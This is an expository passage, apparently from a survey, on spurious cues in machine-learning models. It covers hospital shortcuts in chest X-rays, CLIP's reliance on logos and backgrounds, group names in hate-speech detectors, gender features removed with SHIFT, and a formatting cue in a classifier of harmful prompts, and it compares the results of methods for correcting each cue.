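Adding the attribution signal to a confidence-based error detector, with settings chosen at the NIH, improved it by at most 0.011 and made it worse in Hanoi. Reports with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often at the NIH but right more often in Hanoi, so the detector applied the signal in the wrong direction in Hanoi. The study measured only where the attribution fell, and another property of the maps might work better.

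The same experiment shows that a model can fail at a new hospital without relying on a shortcut. At Stanford, the DenseNet's sensitivity for pulmonary edema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, yet its AUC remained above 0.82. The network still ranked the patients fairly well, but almost none of the sick ones scored above the threshold chosen at the NIH. Developers can correct this by choosing a new threshold on a sample of local images. In Hanoi, its average AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because the labels there were more accurate. The difference between internal and external scores is therefore only a rough measure of shortcut learning.

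### Balancing the data and separating the features

Because so many clues reveal the hospital, developers may do better to break the link between hospital and disease than to remove the clues one at a time. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of adding a second hospital's images to the training data. They tested each model on both hospitals and measured its worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by hospital and diagnosis. Adding the images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases, even though they came from one of the hospitals in the test.

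In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose for the groups that a hospital shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others. Discarding images to equalise disease rates often helped, but some balanced datasets gave worse results than data from one hospital alone.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared balancing with methods that try to separate the cue from the disease inside the network. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest radiographs from Stanford, and the cue was the patient's sex rather than the hospital. They selected training images so that sex predicted the diagnosis in 95% of cases, then reversed the pattern in one of the tests.

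Most of the separation methods divide the network's internal summary of an image into two parts, one for predicting the disease and one for predicting sex. An extra term in the loss penalises any statistical dependence between the parts:

L = L_class + λD(z₁, z₂)

L_class now covers errors in predicting both disease and sex, z₁ and z₂ are the two parts, and D measures their dependence. One version uses distance correlation, which is zero only when the parts are independent. Another uses an extra network to estimate mutual information, which is how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. An adversarial version keeps a single summary and trains it to make sex unpredictable from it.

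Müller and Berens balanced the data by repeating images from the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis until the link between the two weakened, whereas Compton and colleagues tried discarding data. The last column of the table shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the part of the network meant for the disease. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Training method | AUC, original test | AUC, reversed test | Sex readable from disease features |
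|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Balancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Balancing alone raised the AUC by 0.38 on the reversed test and by 0.09 on the original one. The best separation methods added only another 0.01 on the reversed test, well within the variation between training runs. They removed more information about sex from the disease features than balancing alone, but this barely affected the diagnoses. Training took two minutes with balancing, three with distance correlation and balancing, and 52 with mutual information.

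Separation helped more on eye scans with a planted cue, a filter that imitated scanner noise. On the reversed test, the AUC was 0.74 after ordinary training, 0.90 after balancing, and 0.98 after balancing with distance correlation. The first two scores varied between runs by 0.15 and 0.09, while the combined method's score barely varied.

All of these corrections require a label for the cue on every training image, but they don't require inspecting the network. Patient records often include sex and hospital, but usually not contrast, posture or the presence of a technician's token. Müller and Berens, citing DeGrave and colleagues, also note that a model prevented from using one shortcut may switch to another.

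## Spurious cues in pretrained image models

Each model in the previous cases performed one task, so a cue in its training data caused errors in one product. Many developers now start from a general-purpose image model trained by someone else. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the developer trains a small classifier on these lists. If the representation depends heavily on a logo and only weakly on the truck next to it, every classifier that uses it starts with the same weakness.

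CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is one of the most common starting points for building image classifiers. OpenAI trained it on a huge collection of captioned pictures, making each picture's representation more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. The pictures had no class labels such as "truck", so developers could not measure accuracy on a class and split it by group. Text in a picture was useful during training because it often matches the caption. It becomes a spurious cue only when someone builds a classifier for a task where text should not count, and CLIP's developers could not know every such task in advance.

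Other general-purpose models inherit the problem. PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images, also relies on text, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* from BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute. BIFOLD calls such models a "single point of failure".

Further training does not reliably remove a cue. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases tend to persist even when the new training data don't contain them. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) also found that biases carry over, but fairly small changes to the new data could correct them, often with little loss of performance. However, every developer who uses the model would have to know about the cue and make those changes, whereas repairing the pretrained model could help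 them all.

### Why two pictures look alike to a model

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a score, such as "horse", and a pretrained model has no such score. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, explained the similarity of two pictures instead. They measured similarity as a dot product, which multiplies matching numbers in the two representations and adds up the results. Their method, BiLRP, divides the total among pairs of parts, one from each picture:

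BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

Here x and x′ are the pictures and Φₖ is the k-th number in the representation. LRP lists how much each part of a picture contributed to that number, and ⊗ multiplies every item in one list by every item in the other.

Suppose two pictures each contain a logo and a truck, both with the value 1. The first number in each picture's representation is 3 × logo + 1 × truck = 4, and the second is 1 × truck = 1. The similarity is 4 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 17. BiLRP attributes 9 of the 17 to the pair of logos, 6 to the pairs of a logo and a truck, and 2 to the pair of trucks, so the similarity comes mostly from the logos.

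Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to CLIP, PubMedCLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The last two learn from pictures without captions, by producing similar representations for different crops and colourings of the same picture. The explanations pointed to three cues:

- CLIP matched garbage trucks by a logo in the lower left corner, a cue that Anders and colleagues had already found in ImageNet. SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the trucks.
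- CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins all matched pictures of fish by the people in them. CLIP focused on faces and the other two on bodies.
- PubMedCLIP matched chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients by written annotations.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these differences largely to the training methods. Captions often mention things that a model can identify from text or a face in the picture. Cropping favours whatever is in the middle of the picture, which in fishing photographs is often the person.

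### Testing the logo and the people

Kauffmann and colleagues also changed the test data, which gives stronger evidence than attribution maps alone. They trained simple classifiers on each representation to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They pasted a logo onto all 400 truck test pictures. For the fish, they kept only pictures with people and reweighted the species so that a person's presence was less informative.

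| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, all with logo | Fish, original | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP after correction | 85.2% | 85.0% | not tested | not tested |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points, or 18 pictures, and hardly affected the other models. With the logo present, 55.1% of CLIP's errors were other kinds of truck misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models. This confirms that the CLIP classifier relied on the logo.

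The fish results are less clear. SimCLR scored about as badly on pictures without people (78.4%) as on pictures with them, so its drop may have other causes. Barlow Twins did much better without people, at 81.1%. For both models, the errors are better evidence. In more than 70% of their errors on pictures with people, they misidentified the fish as one of the six species that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with labels.

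To correct CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. A feature map records where in the picture a certain pattern appears. Removing one map raised accuracy on the pictures with logos to 83.8%, and removing five recovered all of the lost accuracy. Removing 20 lowered accuracy to 81.2% with or without the logo. The correction did not require retraining CLIP, but a person had to judge that text is irrelevant to recognising trucks. The same edit could harm a product that reads shop signs.

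They did not report a correction for the fish or the X-rays. The X-ray classifier, which used PubMedCLIP, had an average accuracy of 88.6% across patients with and without COVID-19. It classified every NIH image correctly. On images from a more varied collection hosted on GitHub, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly found COVID-19 in 40% of the images from patients without it, though there were only 25 such images. The training data was also partly responsible, because all the images with COVID-19 came from GitHub and 94% of those without it came from the NIH. This is close to the "worst-case confounding" that DeGrave and colleagues described.

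### Fine detail in factory photographs

Factories use anomaly detectors to find defective products. These also learn without labels, usually from pictures of good products alone, and flag anything that looks different. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple one, D2Neighbors, which scores a picture by its distance from the most similar training pictures:

score(x) = softminⱼ ‖x − uⱼ‖²

The uⱼ are the training pictures, and softmin is a smooth version of the minimum. The researchers used photographs of bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

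To see what kind of detail the scores depended on, they added a step that splits each picture into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and puts it back together. This leaves the score unchanged but lets LRP assign part of it to each pattern. Much of the score came from real defects, but some came from irrelevant fine detail, such as wood grain and toothbrush bristles.

The researchers then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, one that smooths away fine detail. The share of defective products that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the pictures had improved. They corrected this by blurring every picture before training and testing. The table gives F1 scores, which count both missed defects and false alarms. PatchCore is a more sophisticated detector that compares small patches using features from a pretrained network.

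| Detector | Original pictures | Smoother pictures | Original, with blur | Smoother, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

PatchCore is one of the few cases where removing a cue also raised the score on the original test, by 0.05. A developer who didn't know about the cue would still see that gain.

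The losses before the correction may overstate the reliance on fine detail. Smoothing lowered the anomaly scores of all products, so more defects fell below the alarm threshold. As with the chest X-rays at Stanford, a new threshold might have recovered part of the loss. Blurring needs no labels for the cue, but someone must judge that fine detail is irrelevant, and that judgment would be wrong if the defects were hairline cracks.

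*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found such shortcuts in every detector it examined. Combining several detectors reduced the problem without requiring anyone to decide which details matter, because the detectors made different mistakes.

### Describing CLIP's attention heads in words

Kauffmann and colleagues used an older network design. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, studied versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which gather information from the patches, and a block called an MLP, which processes it further. Every layer adds its output to a running total, so the final representation is a sum that researchers can take apart:

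M(I) = Pz₀ + Σₗ P aₗ + Σₗ P mₗ

M(I) is the representation of picture I, z₀ is the starting value, and aₗ and mₗ are what the attention heads and the MLP add in layer l. The matrix P converts each term into the space that pictures and captions share. The decomposition and the correction took six steps:

1. They replaced parts of the sum with their averages over many pictures, to see which parts mattered. Averaging all the MLPs lowered the accuracy of ViT-L, one of three versions, from 75.25% to 74.12% on ImageNet. Only the last four attention layers had a large direct effect.
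2. They split the output of those layers into the contributions of individual heads, 64 in ViT-L.
3. They had ChatGPT write 3,498 general descriptions of images, and CLIP turned each into a direction in the shared space.
4. For each head, an algorithm called TextSpan chose the description along whose direction the head's output varied most from picture to picture. It subtracted that direction and chose again, up to 60 times.
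5. A person read the descriptions and labelled the heads. For example, one head's list began with photographs from the Arizona desert, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro, so its label was "geo-locations". Other heads dealt with colours, letters or counting, but some had no clear role.
6. They replaced the contributions of the location heads with their averages.

The method covers only what each head adds directly to the sum. An early head can also affect the result by changing what later layers compute.

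### Removing the location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the correction on Waterbirds, the dataset in which Sagawa and colleagues pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds. CLIP classified each picture by whether the picture's representation was closer to a description of a waterbird or of a landbird. It had no training on Waterbirds, so its reliance on the background came from pretraining. For comparison, the researchers also removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result.

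| CLIP version | Worst group, unchanged | Worst group, best random removal | Worst group, location heads removed | Overall, unchanged | Overall, location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 84.2% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 77.0% | 84.1% |

For ViT-L, accuracy on the worst group, landbirds over water, rose by 25.2 points. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 66.2% to 77.8%, and accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings hardly changed. But the best random removal gained 10 points, so about 15 points is a safer estimate of what the descriptions contributed. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) also improved CLIP without interpreting its heads. It removed heads because image retrieval improved without them, and removing a single head raised average recall by up to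 1.2%.

The largest version, ViT-H, gained the least. After the correction, it still misclassified more than half of the waterbirds over land, and its accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%.

The gain in overall accuracy depends on how many test pictures show a bird on the wrong background. In this test set, half of the 5,794 pictures do, according to the counts in *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025). If only 5% did, the same changes would raise ViT-L's overall accuracy by about one point, from 92% to 93%.

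The correction required no labelled pictures or training, but a person had to read the descriptions and decide that location should not count. The experiment shows that descriptions can locate a known cue in the model. It did not test whether they can reveal an unknown one, because the researchers already knew that the background was the cue. The result also inspired a similar method for text classifiers.

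### Later tests on CLIP

Yeo and colleagues repeated the experiment and again found gains on all three versions, though the gain for ViT-L was smaller, at 17 points. They also tried removing the heads on CounterAnimal, a collection of real photographs of animals in unusual surroundings. Accuracy fell on all three versions, for example from 66.1% to 62.5% on ViT-L. The heads whose removal helped with pasted birds apparently also carried information useful for real animals.

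The paper's own method finds the attention heads automatically. On pictures with the wrong background, it compares the heads that contribute most when CLIP is wrong with those that do when CLIP is right. It averages out the first group and strengthens the second, using bird descriptions written by a language model. Strengthening the second group helped more than averaging out the first. The method raised accuracy on CounterAnimal by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

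The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in their tests. "Just train twice" trains a small classifier on CLIP's representation, then trains it again with more weight on the examples it got wrong. This method does not involve looking inside CLIP.

| Correction | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% | Nothing |
| Removing location heads | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% | A person to label the heads |
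| Automatic, CLIP guesses the backgrounds | 61.8% | 75.5% | 73.7% | Labels for the birds |
| Automatic, backgrounds known | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% | Labels for birds and backgrounds |
| Just train twice | 72.3% | 81.6% | 85.7% | Labels for the birds, and training |
| Just train twice, plus automatic | 86.4% | 89.6% | 89.1% | Labels for birds and backgrounds, and training |

On the two larger versions, training twice did better than any edit to the heads alone. Editing the heads as well added another 3 to 14 points. A developer with labelled pictures could benefit from using both methods, but a developer without labelled pictures would have to rely on a person's reading of the heads.

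Other researchers have obtained similar gains by editing different parts of CLIP. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) removed background concepts from the final representation and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. On wildlife camera photographs, accuracy rose from 6.23% to 18.8%, which is still poor. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reports a 23% gain on waterbirds over land from removing background features traced across layers, compared with 5% from a sparse autoencoder. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) chose features by comparing pictures with and without the cue, so its method requires labels for the cue.

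Written text in pictures can also mislead newer versions of CLIP. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied five sizes of vision transformer and found a small set of attention heads that pass on information about written text. They ranked heads by how much of their attention fell on text, then switched them off one at a time. They kept a head off only if accuracy improved on pictures with misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. This raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes with misleading words added. The search uses labelled pictures, but a program can add the words. They also tried the method on a model for diagnosing skin lesions, and released the edited versions of CLIP for cases where the risk of misleading text outweighs the value of being able to read text.

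*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) removes the need for labels and argues that the search in *Dyslexify* gets noisier in deeper models. These results support Kauffmann and colleagues' diagnosis of CLIP, but nobody appears to have repeated their truck experiment.

Nearly all of this later evidence comes from versions of CLIP, a design from 2021. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* extends the decomposition to other vision transformers. Still, the repeated gains on Waterbirds do not show that the same edits would help the large multimodal models of 2026. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) found that smaller, compressed versions of CLIP still have the background problem, with patches of background outranking the bird in every group of Waterbirds. In photographs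 of celebrities, the person outranked the background. The cue there is part of the person, so masking the background would not remove it.

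## Gender, identity words and punctuation in text classifiers

In text, a spurious cue can be a single word. A word is easier to delete than the traces a hospital leaves across an X-ray, but the classifier may also need that word. Hate-speech detectors have this problem with group names such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black". These words are common in hateful posts, so a detector can learn to treat them as signs of hate and then flag news reports about the same groups.

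Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, studied the problem in BERT, a language model that developers often adapt for classification. They trained it on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. Annotators had labelled 2,027 of the posts hateful. The resulting detector wrongly flagged a New York Times sentence as hateful. The sentence was about ethnic hatred among Africans and contained the word "black".

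### Group names in hate-speech detectors

Kennedy and colleagues found the names by reading a simpler model. They trained a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight, on the same posts and picked out 25 group names from the words with the largest weights. BERT has no such list of weights, because it interprets each word in context. To check whether it relied on the names too, they used an attribution method called sampling and occlusion, which scores a word or phrase p by

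φ(p) = E[s(x) − s(x∖p)]

Here s(x) is the detector's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate", and x∖p is the same text with p masked. E averages over many versions of the text in which a language model has replaced the words near p with other plausible words. Suppose the word "gay" raises the score by 0.8 in one version and by 1.4 in two others. Then φ is 1.2, so the word pushes the detector towards "hate" almost regardless of the surrounding words.

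This method changes the text and measures how much the score changes, so a high value is better evidence that the model relies on a word than a bright spot on a gradient heatmap is. "Jews", "Islam", "Mexican" and "Muslim" were among the 20 words with the highest average scores. Researchers already knew that such detectors could overreact to group names, so the inspection confirmed a suspected cue and showed which words mattered most.

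To correct the detector, Kennedy and colleagues used an attribution penalty, as Rieger and colleagues had done for skin images:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

L′ is the usual loss for wrong answers, the sum covers every listed group name w in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With φ at 1.2, the name adds 0.14 to the loss if α is 0.1, and 1.44 if α is 1. Because the calculation varies the neighbouring words, the penalty mainly discourages reacting to a name regardless of context. The detector can still learn that a name is hateful in combination with particular words. A simpler penalty, also tested, masks the name in the original text only, without varying its neighbours.

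They tested the detectors on posts held back from training and on 12,500 New York Times articles containing the 25 names. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations, so counted every flagged article as a false alarm. The table gives averages over ten runs for the detectors trained on Gab.

| Training | Hateful posts found | F1, Gab posts | False alarms, news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
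| Ordinary | 66.8% | 0.68 | 22.2% |
| Group names deleted from all texts | 60.1% | 0.63 | 10.2% |
| Simpler penalty | 69.7% | 0.64 | 10.6% |
| Sampling and occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0% | 0.70 | 16.8% |
| Sampling and occlusion penalty, α = 1 | 69.4% | 0.67 | 9.9% |

The strong penalty cut false alarms by more than half, wrongly flagging about 1,500 fewer of the 12,500 articles. Its F1 on Gab posts was 0.01 lower than the ordinary detector's, well within the variation between runs. Deleting the names cut false alarms almost as much and needs only a list of words, but the penalty found about 35 more of the 372 hateful posts in the test set.

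The weak penalty was the only correction that improved on the ordinary detector in all three columns, though its gain in F1 was also smaller than the variation between runs. After training with a penalty, "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of important words, while "blamed" and "poisoned" each rose by about 300. The detector apparently relied less on the names of groups and more on what the posts accused them of.

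Kennedy and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and ten of the group names. The ordinary detector raised false alarms less often this time, on 7.7% of the news articles. The strong penalty reduced that rate to 4.6%, while deleting the names instead barely changed it.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments using the original code and got weaker results. On Gab, the weak penalty reduced false alarms from 29.5% to 25.4%, while deleting the names reduced them to 15.7%. On Stormfront, false alarms went from 8.1% to 9.1% with the strong penalty, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On a set of Twitter posts they added, the strong penalty raised F1 from 0.52 to 0.66 and the simpler one raised it to 0.69. These gains on ordinary test data were much larger than either team found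 on Gab or Stormfront, and they started from a weak baseline.

The penalty also slows training. In the original experiments, one pass through the data took 19 minutes with sampling and occlusion and 5 minutes without it. For a company whose main problem is false alarms, deleting the names would be a sensible first attempt. If missing hateful posts also matters, the penalty is worth the extra time, provided the gain holds on the company's own data.

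### A training set without counterexamples

Deleting words is harder when the cue is a person's gender, because a biography reveals it through names, pronouns and many smaller details. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed a method for such cues called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). It finds the sparse autoencoder features that a classifier uses and lets a person delete those irrelevant to the task. The idea was inspired by Gandelsman and colleagues' removal of attention heads from CLIP.

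SHIFT was tested on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The task was to tell professors from nurses. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The classifier was a linear one that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a tiny language model with about 70 million parameters. On the balanced test set, it identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender ("professor" for men, "nurse" for women) 87.4% of the time. Those two figures reveal how the errors were distributed. Let u be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and r the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Then

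(u + r)/2 = 0.619 and (u + 1 − r)/2 = 0.874

which gives u = 0.993 and r = 0.245. The classifier was almost perfect on people like those in its training data and wrong about three-quarters of the others. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data would have shown only the 99%.

SHIFT corrected the classifier in six steps:

1. Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations in every layer of Pythia-70M, using about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features.
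2. They estimated how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were zero.
3. They kept the features with the largest effects, 67 in all.
4. They read each feature by looking at the texts that activated it most and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession. Some of these promoted words associated with women in women's biographies.
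5. They set those 55 features to zero whenever the classifier ran.
6. In an optional last step, they trained the classifier again on the original male professors and female nurses, with the 55 features still off.

An autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, which matters for step 2. Marks and colleagues wrote each vector of activations x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active it is, b is a constant and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The last term accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance. By keeping it in the calculation, they could change one feature and leave everything else in the model as it was.

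The effect of a feature is the classifier's loss with the feature at zero minus its normal loss. The loss m is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct profession. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so the simplest version of the method estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

effect of feature i ≈ −fᵢ · ∂m/∂fᵢ

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and the gradient of the loss with respect to it is −0.3. Setting the feature to zero would raise the loss by about 0.6, which nearly halves the probability of the correct answer, so the classifier relies heavily on it. A gradient describes only small changes, so Marks and colleagues used gradients at ten points between the feature's normal value and zero, which made the estimates more accurate in the early layers.

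### What deleting the gender features gained

The table shows the results on the balanced test set. In the middle column, 50% means that the answers have no relationship with gender.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
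| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Deleting the features raised accuracy by 26.6 points, and retraining raised it another 4.6. The final classifier was as accurate as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data included no labelled biographies of female professors or male nurses. Its worst-group accuracy was still about three points lower than that of the classifier trained on balanced data.

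Accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99% to about 93% when Marks and colleagues deleted the features, then rose to about 95% after retraining. A developer who tested only on people like those in the training data would therefore see the repair as a loss of about four points.

Most of the corrections in the earlier cases would have failed here. There were no examples of the rare combinations for balancing to repeat, and training twice would have found almost no mistakes to give more weight to. The problem resembles the "worst-case confounding" that DeGrave and colleagues described in COVID-19 detection.

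SHIFT gets the missing information from two other sources. The first is the general text used to train the autoencoders, which mentions female professors and male nurses, so gender and profession can end up in separate features. The second is the person who reads the features and decides that gender should not count. Neither source requires labeling more biographies. Once the gender features are off, it is safe to retrain the classifier on the same one-sided data, because it has to rely on what remains, which is mostly evidence about the profession.

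The table also shows that much of the gain was available without the autoencoders' sparse features. The concept bottleneck, another readable classifier that needs no counterexamples, describes each text only by its similarity to a list of concepts, and it reached 83.3%. Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to individual neurons, but they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. When they instead used the gender labels to choose 55 neurons, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

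Using gender labels to choose 55 features gave the same overall accuracy as having a person read and judge them, but accuracy on the worst group was 13 points lower. Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the cue in advance, since the reader only has to judge whether each feature is relevant. But they had built the training set around gender and knew what they were looking for. A fairer test would give the features to someone who had not been told about the cue, ideally in a task where relevance is less obvious, such as predicting deaths from pneumonia.

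### When the dictionary lacks the cue

SHIFT also depends on the autoencoder having features for the cue. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested this by cutting each autoencoder to its first 4,096 features, an eighth of the original number. Worst-group accuracy was then 48.6% after they deleted gender features, and retraining raised it only to 57.1%. The classifier could still use the gender information that remained in the activations.

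They also specialised the full autoencoders by training them further on 8 million tokens of general text that resembled five of the biographies. This raised worst-group accuracy after deletion from 76.0% to 88.5%, but the difference almost disappeared once the classifier was retrained (89.5% against 89.0%). For the autoencoders with 4,096 features, specialising raised the final worst-group accuracy from 57.1% to 88.5%. The extra step could therefore help developers working in a narrow field, where a general autoencoder may lack the relevant features.

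The 12.5-point gain before retraining may overstate the value of specialised autoencoders. Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels from balanced data to choose which features to delete, and measured accuracy at predicting profession to choose how many. Their figures for ordinary autoencoders match those Marks and colleagues got by inspecting the features. Part of the gain could therefore come from the gender labels, which a developer in the original situation would not have.

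### A benchmark based on SHIFT

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned the experiment into a standard test of sparse autoencoders, called spurious correlation removal. It uses four pairs of professions from Bias in Bios, with gender as the cue, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with the cue being whether the review is positive. A program replaces the human reader. It trains a probe to predict the cue, deletes the features that contribute most to that probe, and computes

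score = (A_deleted − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

where the three terms are the accuracy after the deletion, before it, and with a classifier trained directly on the intended label. A score of 1 means that the deletion recovered all the lost accuracy. The original SHIFT result, before retraining, corresponds to (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

Automation makes it practical to run the test on hundreds of autoencoders, but the automated test needs labels for the cue. The benchmark therefore measures how well an autoencoder separates two known concepts. It doesn't test for finding a cue that nobody has labelled, which is the part of SHIFT that would be most useful to a developer.

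*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that the test's scores are a poor guide to an autoencoder's quality. Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, created artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 autoencoders on them. Because the true features were known, Chanin could also build a perfect autoencoder for comparison. When the test deleted ten features, the usual setting, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When it deleted 500, better autoencoders tended to get worse scores, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

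The test also gave odd results on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B. With ten deletions, two of four autoencoders scored lower the longer they trained. Rerunning the test on the same autoencoder with different random choices also changed the score, so differences of less than about 0.03 with ten deletions, or about 0.09 with 500, meant little. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the test.

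Because of these problems, a developer cannot use the benchmark to pick the autoencoder most likely to repair a classifier. The problems do not undermine the accuracy figures for professors and nurses, which come from classifying biographies directly. The original result also looks unusually good next to the benchmark scores. A standard autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.17 in Chanin's runs with ten deletions and 0.35 with 500, far below 0.86. The comparison is loose, because the benchmark edits a single layer and averages over several tasks, while Marks and colleagues edited features in many parts of a much smaller model.

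### Essay formatting in a filter for harmful prompts

Marks and colleagues planted their cue through their choice of training data, but Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, interpretability researchers at Anthropic, found an unplanned one. They reported it in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024) and described the results as preliminary. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, using sparse features from language models as inputs. Most of the training prompts were synthetic. This kind of classifier gives each feature a weight, so the researchers could look up which features mattered most and which prompts activated them.

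One feature with a large weight towards "harmless" responded to instructions for formatting an academic paper, such as a word count or italics for headings. Formatting does not affect whether a request is dangerous. In three of the synthetic datasets, the feature was active in 10% to 15% of prompts, and a strong majority of its activity came from harmless prompts. The classifier had learned a real pattern in the data, which probably arose from how the prompts were generated.

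Bricken and colleagues then set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on all but two of the synthetic test sets, because academic formatting still correlated with harmless prompts in those sets, just as asthma still correlated with survival in the hospital records. Removing this irrelevant cue did not change performance on prompts written by people, which is more disappointing because those prompts are the closest to real use. People may seldom include such formatting, in which case the feature had little effect on that test even before it was removed.

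The discovery still showed that formatting separates the two classes in the data, and a developer who knows this can write harmful and harmless prompts in the same styles. Other researchers have since used the same kind of features to look for unwanted patterns in preference data, the human choices between answers that companies use to train chatbots.

Bricken and colleagues argue that sparse features are particularly well suited to finding spurious cues in text. Word counts are also easy to interpret, but they would miss a general idea such as "instructions for formatting a paper", which people can express in many ways. Individual neurons are harder to interpret and respond to a wider mix of things. For comparison, the researchers looked up the examples behind the largest weights in a classifier trained on raw activations. Several of the examples that counted towards "harmless" contained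 polite thanks, which proved a much weaker cue than the formatting.

### Final punctuation in a detector of AI text

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B for 113 classification tasks, including telling text by ChatGPT from text by people. A single sparse feature distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, which is high for one feature, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation.

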